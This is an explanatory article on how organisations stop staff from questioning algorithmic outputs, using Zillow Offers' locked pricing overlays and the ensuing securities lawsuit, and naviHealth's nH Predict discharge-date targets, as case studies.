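# When organisations stop staff from questioning an algorithm's output

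## Automated valuations and the staff who check them

Many organisations use software to calculate a figure on which money or someone's treatment depends, and employ staff to check it before anyone acts on it. Some then prevent those staff from acting on what they find. For example, software at a company that buys and resells homes might price a three-bedroom house at $400,000. A pricing analyst sees in the photographs that the house next door is derelict, and thinks $380,000 is more accurate. One company might let the analyst enter the lower figure, while another might require them to send the case to a supervisor with a note. A third might give analysts only an "approve" button and a weekly target for approvals.

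To judge these arrangements one has to know where the $400,000 came from and how far wrong such figures tend to be.

### How software values a house

An automated valuation model is software that estimates what a property is worth from data on the property, past sales and the market. Lenders use such programs when they underwrite loans and monitor their portfolios, as the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, notes in setting quality standards for them. (The US statute behind those standards defines the term more narrowly, to cover models that value the collateral for mortgages.)

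Developers build a model of this kind from a large set of past sales. In the standard set-up, which *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) lays out, they record for each sale *i* a list of features *Xᵢ*, such as floor area, number of rooms and map coordinates, together with the price *yᵢ*. The model turns the features into a predicted price *ŷᵢ*, and training adjusts the model to make some overall measure of error as small as possible. A common choice is the mean squared error:

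(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under squared error, a $20,000 miss counts four times as much as a $10,000 miss. Older models were mostly hedonic regressions, which put a price on each attribute of a house and add them up. Developers have since moved towards machine learning, including neural networks.

A human valuer usually starts from comparables, which are similar houses with known prices, and adjusts for differences. If the house being valued is in better condition than the comparable, the estimate goes up. Comparables can also expose a model's mistakes. *Comparables XAI* (2026), a study of ways to explain house-price predictions, included a tutorial in which the AI predicted $554,400 for a comparable whose actual price was $600,000, which is 7.6% too low. Anyone who sees that error has some reason to suspect that the AI's estimate for a similar unsold house is also too low.

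The Zestimate, which the property website Zillow has published since 2006, is a prominent automated valuation. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, describe an algorithm that finds similar homes recently on the market and averages their prices. Zillow itself describes a neural network that draws on tax assessors' records and feeds from listing services and brokerages, uses sales from an area up to the size of a county, and estimates the value of 116 million homes. An owner who disagrees with the estimate can correct the recorded facts about the home, but nobody can alter a single property's Zestimate by hand.

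*How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026), an estate agent's guide for sellers, quotes Zillow's figures of August 2026, which put the median error at 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it. Half of the off-market estimates therefore miss the sale price by more than 7.20%. In the detailed tables that Zillow dated July 2025, about one off-market estimate in six was out by over 20%. The off-market median error also varied by city. It was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh.

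The two national figures differ so much because the model can use the listing once an owner lists a home. The listing includes the asking price, so some of the accuracy on listed homes comes from a person having already set a sensible price. A company that buys homes directly from their owners often has no listing, so the off-market figure is the better guide to what its analysts face.

A single number also doesn't show how uncertain a valuation is. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) gives the example of a house valued at 1 million, where a 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.1 million has very different implications from one of 0.5 to 1.5 million. Zillow publishes a similar range beside its estimates. In its own example, a Zestimate of $260,503 has an estimated sale range of $226,638 to $307,394, or 13% below the estimate to 18% above it.

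The analyst's complaint concerns a gap of $20,000 on $400,000, or 5%, which is well inside the usual error for an off-market home. The analyst can think the software is wrong about this house without believing that it has broken down.

### Value today, resale price and offer

Whether 5% matters depends on the business. An iBuyer makes quick cash offers for homes, with prices set largely by software, and then resells the homes. Opendoor started in 2014, and Zillow followed in 2018 with Zillow Offers, which it decided to close in 2021 after heavy losses. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied the trade using transaction records in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*. The seller gets an offer within hours, whereas a listed house in the same markets took roughly 90 days to sell. In return, the seller accepts about 3.6% less than similar homes fetch, or some $9,000. The company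 resells about half its homes within three months and three-quarters within six, at a gross return of around 5%. The business continues. Opendoor bought 1,706 homes in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1,169 in the quarter before, according to RISMedia's *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report* (2026).

If the gross return is 5%, an offer that is 5% too high eliminates it. The software is also likely to miss some things about a house. Buchak and colleagues found that recorded characteristics, together with location and date, explained over 80% of the variation in prices when iBuyers were involved, compared with 68% in other sales. They infer that ordinary buyers and sellers use information missing from the data, such as a view, the quality of the nearby park, or a neighbour's badly kept house. The seller probably knows about all of these, but the analyst with the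 photographs may be the only person at the company who does.

An iBuyer works with three prices. Its valuation model estimates what the house would sell for today. The company will resell the house months later, so it also needs a forecast of the resale price. It uses both numbers to decide what to offer. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and the company expects prices to rise 2% before it resells the house for $408,000. It allows $10,000 for repairs, $20,000 for holding and selling the house, and $8,000 for profit, so it offers $370,000. If the market falls 2% instead, the house sells for $392,000 and the company loses $8,000, even though its estimate of today's value was correct.

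Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024), in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case on Zillow Offers, stress how much harder the forecast is. The company has to predict a price without knowing when the house will sell, and the longer the wait, the more the price can move. They also point out that Zillow calculates its published error by comparing the sale price with the Zestimate on the day of the sale. A median error of 1.78% therefore describes how well the model values a listed home at the moment it sells, not how well anyone can forecast a resale price five months ahead.

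Companies can merge these numbers on purpose. In February 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate was now its initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. The Texas television station KVIA reported that a Zillow employee still inspected the home, listed the repairs it needed and adjusted the final offer. But Zillow was now using its published estimate of a home's present value as the opening bid in a deal whose outcome depended on a later price.

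An analyst who calls a price too high could mean that the house is not worth that much today, or that it will not be by the time the company sells it. The analyst may also accept both the current valuation and the forecast but think the company is bidding too much. Different evidence would settle each objection. For example, a derelict house next door affects the value today, while a rise in mortgage rates mainly affects the forecast.

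### Overriding and deferring

An override is a person's decision to depart from an algorithm's output. The FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, reproduces 2011 US guidance to banks that refers to output users have "ignored, altered, or reversed" based on expert judgment. Replacing an algorithm's valuation of $400,000 with $380,000 is an override, and so is declining to bid.

Adherence is how often, or how closely, staff follow an algorithm's output. The two measures can give different results. If two analysts each change ten prices in a hundred, one by 1% and the other by 15%, both follow the software in 90% of cases, but the second follows it much less closely. High adherence is hard to interpret by itself, because it can come from a good model, inattentive staff, or staff who have no choice.

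Enforced deference is an organisation's use of orders, targets, penalties or software limits to give staff no choice but to follow an output they have reason to doubt. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report an instance at Zillow Offers in 2021, when the company prevented its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's values and asked them to stop questioning those values.

Automation bias, a person's own tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can produce the same approvals even when nobody has ordered them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithmic risk score, and asked them to decide. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and the participants anchored on the number. In the house-buying company, the equivalent is an analyst who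 glances at $400,000, finds it plausible and never looks at the house next door. Better training or a different screen might help that analyst, but would not help a colleague who has already spotted the derelict house and is not allowed to change the price.

Some rules against overrides are justified because they exclude a bad reason for departing from a model's output while still allowing good ones. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, tells banks that they must not ignore the outputs of a model they have approved, even when those outputs fall short of commercial expectations. A lending team that is behind on its sales target cannot set aside a poor credit score for that reason. Staff can still override the model, but they must document and justify the override and get approval at the right level. The bank's model developers and validators must also examine whether the reason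 was a weakness in the model.

A manager who goes ahead against an analyst's advice may be knowingly taking a risk rather than enforcing deference. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, accepts that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before its validation is finished. Sound practice then means paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the relevant people about them, and considering controls such as limits on the model's use. A head of pricing might similarly read the analyst's note, agree that $380,000 is probably right, and pay $400,000 anyway to get a foothold in the neighbourhood. That may be poor business, but someone with the authority to weigh the analyst's doubt did so and answered for the decision.

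These categories can be hard to tell apart. A company might tell its analysts "Do not change the computed price" because it has measured their changes and found that they made matters worse, and it might still read what the analysts write. Another company might use the same rule because it wants to buy more houses this quarter and would prefer not to hear objections. Since the wording is the same, one has to find out what each company does with a doubt that comes with evidence.

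### Correcting a case and finding a fault in the system

When the analyst lowers the price of one house, it changes one purchase, but the analyst may also have found the first sign that the software is overpricing a whole city. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats correcting single outputs and correcting the system as separate layers of work, alongside another layer for legal and contractual compliance. In the layer called real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, or change how the organisation uses it. The paper's example is a designer who monitors a model for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world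 becomes less like the model's training data.

The framework gives these jobs to different people, but they are connected because the corrections that front-line staff make are evidence about the system. Under the guidance reproduced by the FDIC, overrides were an indication that the model was in some respect not working as intended or had limitations, and banks were expected to track how the overrides turned out. According to the guidance, the model often needed revision if staff overrode it at a high rate or if their overrides consistently improved on it. Consistent improvement is the stronger sign, because a high rate might only mean that the staff are stubborn.

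The pattern of staff corrections can show what kind of error the software is making. Fu and colleagues use "error" for any gap between an estimate and the true value, and note that it can be systematic bias or random noise. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 houses, each priced at about $400,000. If the software's errors are noise, good corrections will raise some prices and lower others, and each will fix one offer. Noise still costs an iBuyer money, because sellers accept offers that are too high more readily than offers that are too low, a problem known as adverse selection. If the market has turned and the software prices every house 3% too high, the corrections will mostly lower the prices. The excess over the 100 houses is $1.2 million, and it will keep growing until someone changes the model.

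A single correction can't reveal the model's bias, because the reason for it may be local, such as a derelict house next door. An analyst who fixes each offer without reporting it may also hide the bias from the people who maintain the model. Someone has to record the corrections and the reasons for them, then compare them with one another and with what the houses later sold for.

A company can therefore forbid analysts to change a price but still ask them to log each price they think is wrong, and by how much. It would make some purchases that an analyst could have improved, but it could still notice if 80 of the last 100 objections were that the price was too high. If it told analysts to stop questioning the valuations altogether, it would lose both the corrections and the chance to notice such a pattern.

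## Zillow Offers: how analysts' prices were overruled

Most of the public detail about how Zillow Offers overruled its analysts comes from one side of a lawsuit. In May 2022, investors who had lost money on Zillow's shares filed the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) in a federal court in Seattle, accusing the company and three executives of misleading them about how it priced homes. The complaint relies on five former employees and on articles that The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider published after the business closed. It does not name the employees, and calls each of them "he" to hide their identities. Only one, an acquisitions analyst for a market in the western United States, priced homes. Another was a senior data scientist who forecast how many homes Zillow would buy, and the other three worked on renovations.

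No trial has yet tested the former employees' accounts, but the two sides agree on some of the facts. Zillow itself published its purchases and losses. Its lawyers have also written of "Zillow's use of" the price adjustments at the centre of the case, in a passage that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington quotes in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). The two sides disagree about what the adjustments were for and whether investors should have heard about them. The evidence of how large the adjustments were, and of what staff said about them at the time, comes mainly from the former employees' memories.

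### A model that priced too low

Richard Barton, one of Zillow's founders, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set Zillow Offers a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. He planned for Zillow to make money from sellers' fees and from services such as mortgages and title insurance, rather than by reselling homes at higher prices. As a "guardrail", the company aimed to keep the return on a home, before interest, between a 2% loss and a 2% profit.

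Under that rule, a large profit counts as a pricing error. Zillow made 6.68% on the homes it sold in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.49% in the first quarter of 2021. Purchases meanwhile barely grew, from 1,789 homes to 1,856. In May 2021 the finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned", and that Zillow was refining its models "to catch up with the rapid acceleration in home price appreciation". Because house prices were rising faster than the models assumed, many owners could get more elsewhere and refused Zillow's offers, and Zillow made unexpectedly large profits on the homes it did buy.

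The data scientist attended monthly planning meetings of about fifty people, where the missed target came up often. He learned that the company had concluded it was "under-modeling" the rise in prices, and that it had significantly underpriced homes in the first four months of the year. The Wall Street Journal, which the complaint quotes at length, described a tense meeting that spring at which a senior vice president said, "This is code red." Zillow Offers was heading to miss its annual purchase target by a wide margin and was falling behind Opendoor.

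Zillow could correct the forecasting model, or leave it alone and raise the offers some other way. In June it announced a new version of the Zestimate, which it said would react faster to the market. According to the investors, it had already started raising offers by hand.

### What happened to an analyst's price

Staff knew the effort to buy more homes as Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. The company gave them bottles of Heinz and water bottles that looked like condiment containers. The witnesses date the project's start from February to June 2021, perhaps because they encountered different parts of it at different times.

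Before the project, an offer usually began with the Zestimate. A pricing expert adjusted that figure, and computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. This produced an initial offer. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs. Zillow had already dropped the expert's adjustment from its opening bids for eligible homes in February 2021, when it began using the Zestimate itself as the bid, according to the district court's summary of the complaint.

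The former analyst says he entered a home's details in a pre-programmed spreadsheet and worked out a price, which a machine-learning model then adjusted. From about March 2021, he says, the spreadsheet added another number, from the Offer Calibration System (OCS). He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one.

The data scientist, who was less close to this arrangement, calls the addition a "gross pricing overlay", meaning an amount that a rule in the system adds to a calculated price after the model has run and the analyst has finished. He believed that the OCS value was one component of the overlay and that Zillow's pricing team set both. He also says that Zillow did not change its algorithms to raise the offers.

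By his account, the first overlay arrived around the end of May and raised offers by about 400 basis points on average. Further increases took the total to between 700 and 800 basis points by July, averaged over all markets. The software valued the house next to the derelict one at $400,000, and the analyst thinks it is worth $380,000. An overlay of 7.5% raises the starting point for the offer to $408,500, which is above the software's original valuation despite the analyst's $20,000 correction.

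The analyst at Zillow remembers OCS additions of around $10,000 at first. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000, or just over 9%. The largest addition he recalls was $100,000. The additions also became more common, affecting about 10% of offers at the start, nearly half by the summer and 90% by September. He says they continued until November.

These accounts do not fit together exactly. The Wall Street Journal reported that the overlay could add as much as 7%, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7% to 8% unless several additions were combined. The analyst also saw OCS values about two months before the data scientist's first overlay. The analyst worked in a single western market and the data scientist with national averages, and both were recalling events from the year before. The accounts agree that the extra amount was added last, and in the analyst's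 case the person who had priced the house could not remove it.

Zillow also raised its offers by subtracting less for repairs. One renovation manager says the average budget per house fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500. Another says that by June or July Zillow often waived some or all of the deduction. The company also cut what it paid contractors, and many of them stopped taking its jobs. In one southeastern market, the number of homes awaiting renovation reached about 1,000 by September, up from the usual 300 or so. Each waiting home cost Zillow money every day and left it exposed for longer to a change in the market. The smaller deductions and the delays make it harder to say how much of the eventual loss came from the overlays.

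### Record purchases and the closure

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, more than five times as many as in the first. In August it told shareholders that its record purchases in the second quarter partly reflected "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". It did not mention overlays, but said it had been "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market". Its lawyers later argued that this gave investors enough information to work out the rest.

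The data scientist thinks Project Ketchup ended unofficially around that time, when Zillow Offers knew it would reach its annual target. He does not think anyone removed the overlay.

On October 18 Zillow said it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that 66% of the homes Zillow was selling were listed for less than it had paid, by an average of 4.5%. In Phoenix the share was 93.4%. On November 2 the company announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to write off another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. The total could reach $569 million, although the complaint also gives it as $560 million. Barton said the company expected to lose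 5% to 7% on the homes it held.

### How the company answered objections

Analysts first heard of the OCS additions in weekly emails. These told them not to be "alarmed" if their values changed.

The former analyst told his manager that the additions were "screwing the value" of the homes. He says she never followed up. As the amounts grew, he and other members of the acquisitions team complained to the machine-learning team in a Slack channel. He says that team was "completely adamant" that the machine learning was working as it should and that the OCS amount was correct.

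The analyst had a personal reason to care, because the company judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations and a large addition worsened his figures. It also asked him to explain why homes had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days. He says he always concluded that the house would have sold at his price and that the OCS value had made it too expensive. No witness describes these reviews leading to any change in the overlays. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to get a model changed, and the analyst lacked the influence.

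Staff elsewhere got a different answer. When the data scientist asked his superior whether the company was worried about overpricing, the superior replied that other people made those decisions and that the company was now willing to take more risk. One of the renovation managers says that, at regional meetings from May onwards, his general manager said Zillow was deliberately overpaying on instructions from its leadership. At another meeting, the reason given was market share. Bloomberg's sources also recalled managers assuring them that this was all part of the plan.

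The machine-learning team defended the number as accurate, while the field managers admitted it was too high but defended the decision to pay it. Resale prices could have shown whether the number was accurate. The managers' decision depended on a judgment about whether market share was worth a loss on each house, and unsold homes in one western market could not settle that. If the executives really had chosen to overpay, they were knowingly taking a risk, and someone could have told the analysts so and asked them how large the risk was becoming. The analyst says he heard only that the number was right.

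### Was there an order to stop questioning the algorithm?

Gudigantala and Mehrotra write in their teaching case that Zillow asked its pricing experts to stop questioning the algorithm's values, but the court papers do not document such an order. The part of the complaint about staff objections describes staff being overruled, reassured or given no answer. It quotes no email telling anyone to stop, and no witness in it recalls a manager saying so. The newspaper reports it quotes do not document an order either. The Wall Street Journal wrote that some employees complained about pricing on Slack and in meetings, and that the company left their concerns largely unaddressed or told them "the model was working as intended".

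If a witness had described an order to stop asking questions, the investors' lawyers would have had good reason to include it, because to win they must show that executives knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about whether they were. The lack of a reported order is only weak evidence that managers gave none. One former pricing analyst cannot speak for every team in some two dozen markets, and a manager can give such an order aloud.

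The Wall Street Journal's sources described Zillow as "offering prices well above what its algorithm and analysts picked as market value". If that is right, managers overruled both the analysts and the valuation model. This account is better supported than the popular one, in which Zillow trusted its algorithm over its experts.

The analysts nonetheless faced a form of enforced deference. A locked spreadsheet cell kept the 7% in the price however often they objected, without anyone having to order it. The people who answered their objections also presented the number as the product of machine learning, so to the analysts this may have felt much like being told to trust the algorithm.

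### A failed forecast or a mark-up

Zillow blamed its losses on poor predictions. Barton said in November 2021 that the company had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quotes Zillow as reporting that its pricing errors had been "far more volatile" than it expected. Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) maintains that the pricing models did improve, but that later data showed the improvement was too small to make the business viable. The brief presents the manual adjustments as a way of keeping up with volatile house prices. In 2022 Zillow went further, arguing that applying the overlays was no different from adjusting the models.

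The investors say that no fault in the forecast could explain a sudden fivefold rise in purchases. Their *Brief in Opposition* (Berman, Kathrein and colleagues, 2026) states that Zillow's managers "had overridden the pricing model". It calls the overlays subsidies that pushed offers well above what buyers would pay on resale. On this view, Zillow made high offers to gain market share and then blamed the software for the cost.

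At first sight the size of the losses favours the investors. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 when Zillow buys it and still worth $400,000 when Zillow sells it. With an overlay of 7.5% the company pays $430,000 and loses $30,000, which is 7.0% of what it paid. In general an overlay of *m* on a correct price produces a loss of

m / (1 + m)

before any fees and costs. Overlays of 7% and 8% give losses of 6.5% and 7.4%. Barton expected to lose 5% to 7%. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), also remarked that the overpayment was approximately the same percentage as the overlays.

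But a failed forecast would produce the same loss. Suppose Zillow added the $30,000 because it expected the house to sell for $430,000 by the autumn, and prices then stopped rising. It would again pay $430,000, sell for $400,000 and lose 7.0%. The match between the overlays and the losses suggests that Zillow lost roughly the amount it added, but it cannot show why Zillow added that amount.

The evidence on how the company chose the number is mixed. Several details support Zillow. It had found that its model underestimated price growth, so it had a reason to correct the forecast upwards. The overlays varied by region, as house-price growth does. Even the former analyst, the investors' own witness, believed that the OCS values reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, although he could give no specific basis for this.

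Other details are hard to explain as forecasting. Zillow told shareholders it was testing price elasticity, which is how many more owners accept when the offer goes up, and a company can study that without predicting future prices. The renovation manager heard more than once that the overpayment was deliberate. The overlays began when Zillow was missing a purchase target, and the project's name referred to catching up. But if the target had been the only reason for the overlays, somebody would probably have removed them once Zillow was close to meeting it, and the data scientist thinks nobody did.

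Both explanations can be partly true, since a manager who believes the model is too low and also wants more houses has two reasons to pick a number at the high end. At the meeting where the data scientist heard about the new strategy, managers said they would adjust offers "aggressively" to keep up with a "hot" market. He also recalls hearing there that the company had become more willing to take risks. It may be impossible to tell afterwards how much of the 7% came from each motive unless someone wrote the reasoning down.

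### Were the analysts' own prices right?

The analysts were not necessarily right, even though Zillow lost half a billion dollars after overruling them. A few months earlier, a pricing process that included them had produced offers that were too low. If Zillow had left their prices alone in the spring of 2021, it would probably have gone on losing houses to Opendoor.

The analysts may not have caused the earlier error. According to the data scientist, Zillow concluded internally that it had underestimated how much prices would rise. An offer can be poor because the forecast is wrong, even if an analyst has valued the house correctly at the time. Some evidence also suggests that Zillow's valuations were good at the time. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners refused an offer and sold on the open market, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer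 by less than 1%. That is difficult to reconcile with significant underpricing in the same months. However, Humphries was promoting the service on television, and an average can look accurate when large errors in both directions cancel out.

Zillow's published results give a rough idea of how large an increase was reasonable. The homes it sold in the second quarter of 2021 had cost it 87.1% of revenue to buy, and it made 5.76% on them before interest. By the data scientist's dates, Zillow must have bought most of these homes before the overlays. If it had paid 4% more for each, its costs would have risen by about 3.5 points of revenue, leaving a profit of 2.3%, just above the guardrail. If it had paid 7.5% more, costs would have risen by 6.5 points, leaving a loss of 0.8%, which is inside the range the company had set itself.

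So the overlays were not absurd given that spring's figures. An analyst who wanted no increase was probably asking for offers that were too low. But the calculation assumes that prices would keep rising as fast as they had in early 2021 until the homes were resold, and it leaves little room for error. Zillow then bought five times as many homes and took longer to repair them. By late summer, an analyst had a much stronger case against a 7% addition than in May, but according to the former analyst, Zillow was applying the additions to more offers at that time.

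The direct evidence that the analysts' prices were better comes from that one man's look-back reviews, which have obvious weaknesses. He was assessing his own work, in a job where the additions hurt his performance figures. He also reviewed only homes that had failed to sell, so he never saw those that sold quickly with a large overlay. Zillow had probably asked too much for a house that sat unsold for 90 days, and a reviewer who saw only such houses would tend to blame whatever had raised the price.

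A fairer test would compare the resale price of every home Zillow bought in a given month with both the analyst's price and the price after the overlay. It would also have to allow for the homes Zillow would not have won at the analyst's price. The spreadsheets should have held both earlier prices for each home, but the complaint's account of the overlays includes no such comparison.

### What the courts have decided

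The lawsuit concerns Zillow's shares, so the courts have had to decide only limited questions about houses. The investors argue that in August and September 2021 Zillow misled them by crediting its growth to better pricing models and strong demand, when the growth came from overlays. They also argue that Zillow misdescribed its savings on renovations, but they do not claim that it wronged its analysts.

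In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused Zillow's request to dismiss the case, except for claims over two statements about future savings. At that stage a judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and decide whether they add up to a plausible claim. Zilly therefore rejected Zillow's argument that overlays and model adjustments were the same thing, because it contradicted the complaint. The ruling's background section states that Zillow raised its offers by 400 to 800 basis points, but the judge was summarising the investors' allegations there and made no finding that they were correct.

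In August 2024 the same judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, allowed the case to proceed as a class action for people who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021. This time the judge weighed some evidence, on the narrower question of whether the disputed statements had affected Zillow's share price. Zillow had to show that they had no effect, and the judge found that it had not done so. The judge left other possible reasons for the fall in the shares for later.

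Zillow's *Cert Petition* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, records that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in October 2024 to review the lower court's decision. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in September 2025. Zillow had argued that it did not reveal the manual overlays until November 9 and 17, 2021, after the period the case covers, so the fall in its shares before then could not have been a reaction to them. The judges replied that earlier announcements had already revealed new information about the extent of Zillow's pricing troubles. They were reviewing whether the lower court had abused its discretion, and they did not decide what had caused the losses on the homes.

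The appeals court declined to rehear the case in January 2026. Real Estate News (2026) reported that Zillow then argued to the Supreme Court that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and had never said they were highly accurate. The justices denied the petition on October 5, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The denial leaves the lower ruling in place but does not decide who is right.

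The trial was scheduled to start on April 26. RISMedia reported that both sides asked to move it to August 2, 2027, and the investors' *Brief in Opposition* gives the current date as September 2027. A jury could find that Zillow misled its shareholders without deciding whether the analysts had priced the homes correctly. But a trial may be the first time the people who set the overlays have to explain under oath how they chose the numbers.

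## How organisations make staff follow an algorithm

The locked spreadsheet cell at Zillow Offers is an extreme case. Most organisations that want staff to follow an algorithm let them depart from it, but make doing so slow, visible or risky. The table ranks six common methods from weakest to strongest, by how much an employee can still do about an output that looks wrong.

| Means | What the employee can still do | What record of disagreement survives |
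|---|---|---|
| A default that takes effort to change | Change it, at the cost of some time | The changes, but no trace of doubts that seemed too small to bother with |
| A required written reason | Change it and explain why | The change and the reason, if staff write what they really think |
| A second person's approval | Ask for a change | The request and the answer, if the system keeps refused requests |
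| A tracked override rate | Change it, knowing that a manager counts the changes | The changes, minus those that staff held back to keep their rate down |
| An adherence target with discipline behind it | Change it until the allowance runs out, then risk a penalty | Few changes, and perhaps some complaints in messages or appraisals |
| A field nobody can edit | Complain, or refuse to do the work | Emails and chat messages, and the employee's own figure if the system stores it elsewhere |

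The ranking is approximate. A supervisor who refuses every request to override the algorithm prevents overrides as effectively as a locked field does, and recording override rates puts no pressure on staff if no manager looks at them.

Some methods lower in the table preserve more of the record of disagreement than those above them. Making staff explain each override is tedious for them, but it leaves more evidence than letting them change figures freely. Targets damage the record most, because they affect what people enter. Suppose a pricing analyst doubts 20 of 100 house prices and knows that managers question anyone who changes more than ten. The analyst changes the ten worst and approves the rest, so the company's data show agreement on 90 prices when the analyst agreed with only 80. A locked field can damage the record less than a target does. At Zillow Offers, for example, the spreadsheet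 presumably kept the analyst's own price beside the higher one.

### naviHealth and the predicted discharge date

naviHealth manages the care of older Americans who have left hospital but are not ready to go home. It works for Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that provide an alternative to traditional Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for about $2.5 billion. Much of what outsiders know about its methods comes from four stories that Casey Ross and Bob Herman wrote in 2023 for the health news site STAT, and which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. They obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of whom asked to stay anonymous.

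The company's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation and produces a target discharge date. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's illnesses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software then finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. For one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated 17 days. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some past patients left because they could no longer pay. Past stays are therefore an imperfect guide to how much time patients need.

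Several former employees thought the forecast was useful. They objected to what managers did with it after the takeover, when the predicted date became one they had to hit. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target for the variance between their patients' actual and predicted stays:

(actual days − predicted days) / predicted days

The company set a target for each case manager's patients, taken together, to stay less than 3% longer than the algorithm forecast. In 2023 it lowered the limit to 1%, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for just under 101 days in total.

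The case manager for the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total was 459 days, and a 1% allowance was less than five extra days across all 27. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days but who had a prescription for intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Keeping that patient until the treatment ended would take more than three times the whole allowance. Stays shorter than forecast added days to the allowance, and the 2023 target counted them even when patients left because they had to return to hospital.

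Even with a good forecast, many case managers would miss a target this tight. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, and individual stays differ from its forecasts with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), or 9% of the forecast. With that many patients each, about 46% of case managers would exceed the 1% limit by chance. Over many thousands of patients, these differences average out, so 1% could be a sensible figure for checking the company as a whole. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. But STAT found the target in a document listing one case manager's goals for 2023, and in a presentation showing a group of employees their monthly performance.

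Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, says naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late, so her dismissal doesn't show that a case manager could lose the job over length of stay alone. Other former employees described milder pressure, saying managers asked whether they needed retraining if they repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date. Lynch also says her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing against the end of their payments. Patients can get the decision overturned by appealing, so the supervisor's complaint gave Lynch a reason to discourage appeals.

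UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to deny care or give employees an incentive to do so. It said that doctors make every denial under Medicare's coverage rules, and that supervisors look into the reasons when a case manager misses the target. Sworn statements accompanying UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describe the procedure. About 1,500 case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, review patients who are already in a nursing home. They can approve more days but not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot establish that the care is necessary sends the case to one of about 122 doctors. nH Predict helps set the date of each review, though the coordinator can choose another.

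Most of this is compatible with what the former employees say. A coordinator might think a patient needs another week but have no days left under the target. Approving the week would be risky, while referring the case to a doctor would be safe. If the doctor refused, the company could truthfully say that only a doctor denied care, even though the one person who had met the patient wanted to approve the extra week.

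The procedure then depends on how carefully the doctor reviews the case. In 2021 employees complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In at least two of the cases staff raised that year, the patient still needed intravenous antibiotics. A senior manager later told STAT the company was unaware of these complaints.

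There is also some evidence that doctors used the forecast. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a naviHealth doctor cited a forecast of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, another of naviHealth's clients, stopped paying on the 17th day. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that naviHealth's doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse a patient admission to a nursing home. To support this, they cite a narrower sworn statement that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a doctor.

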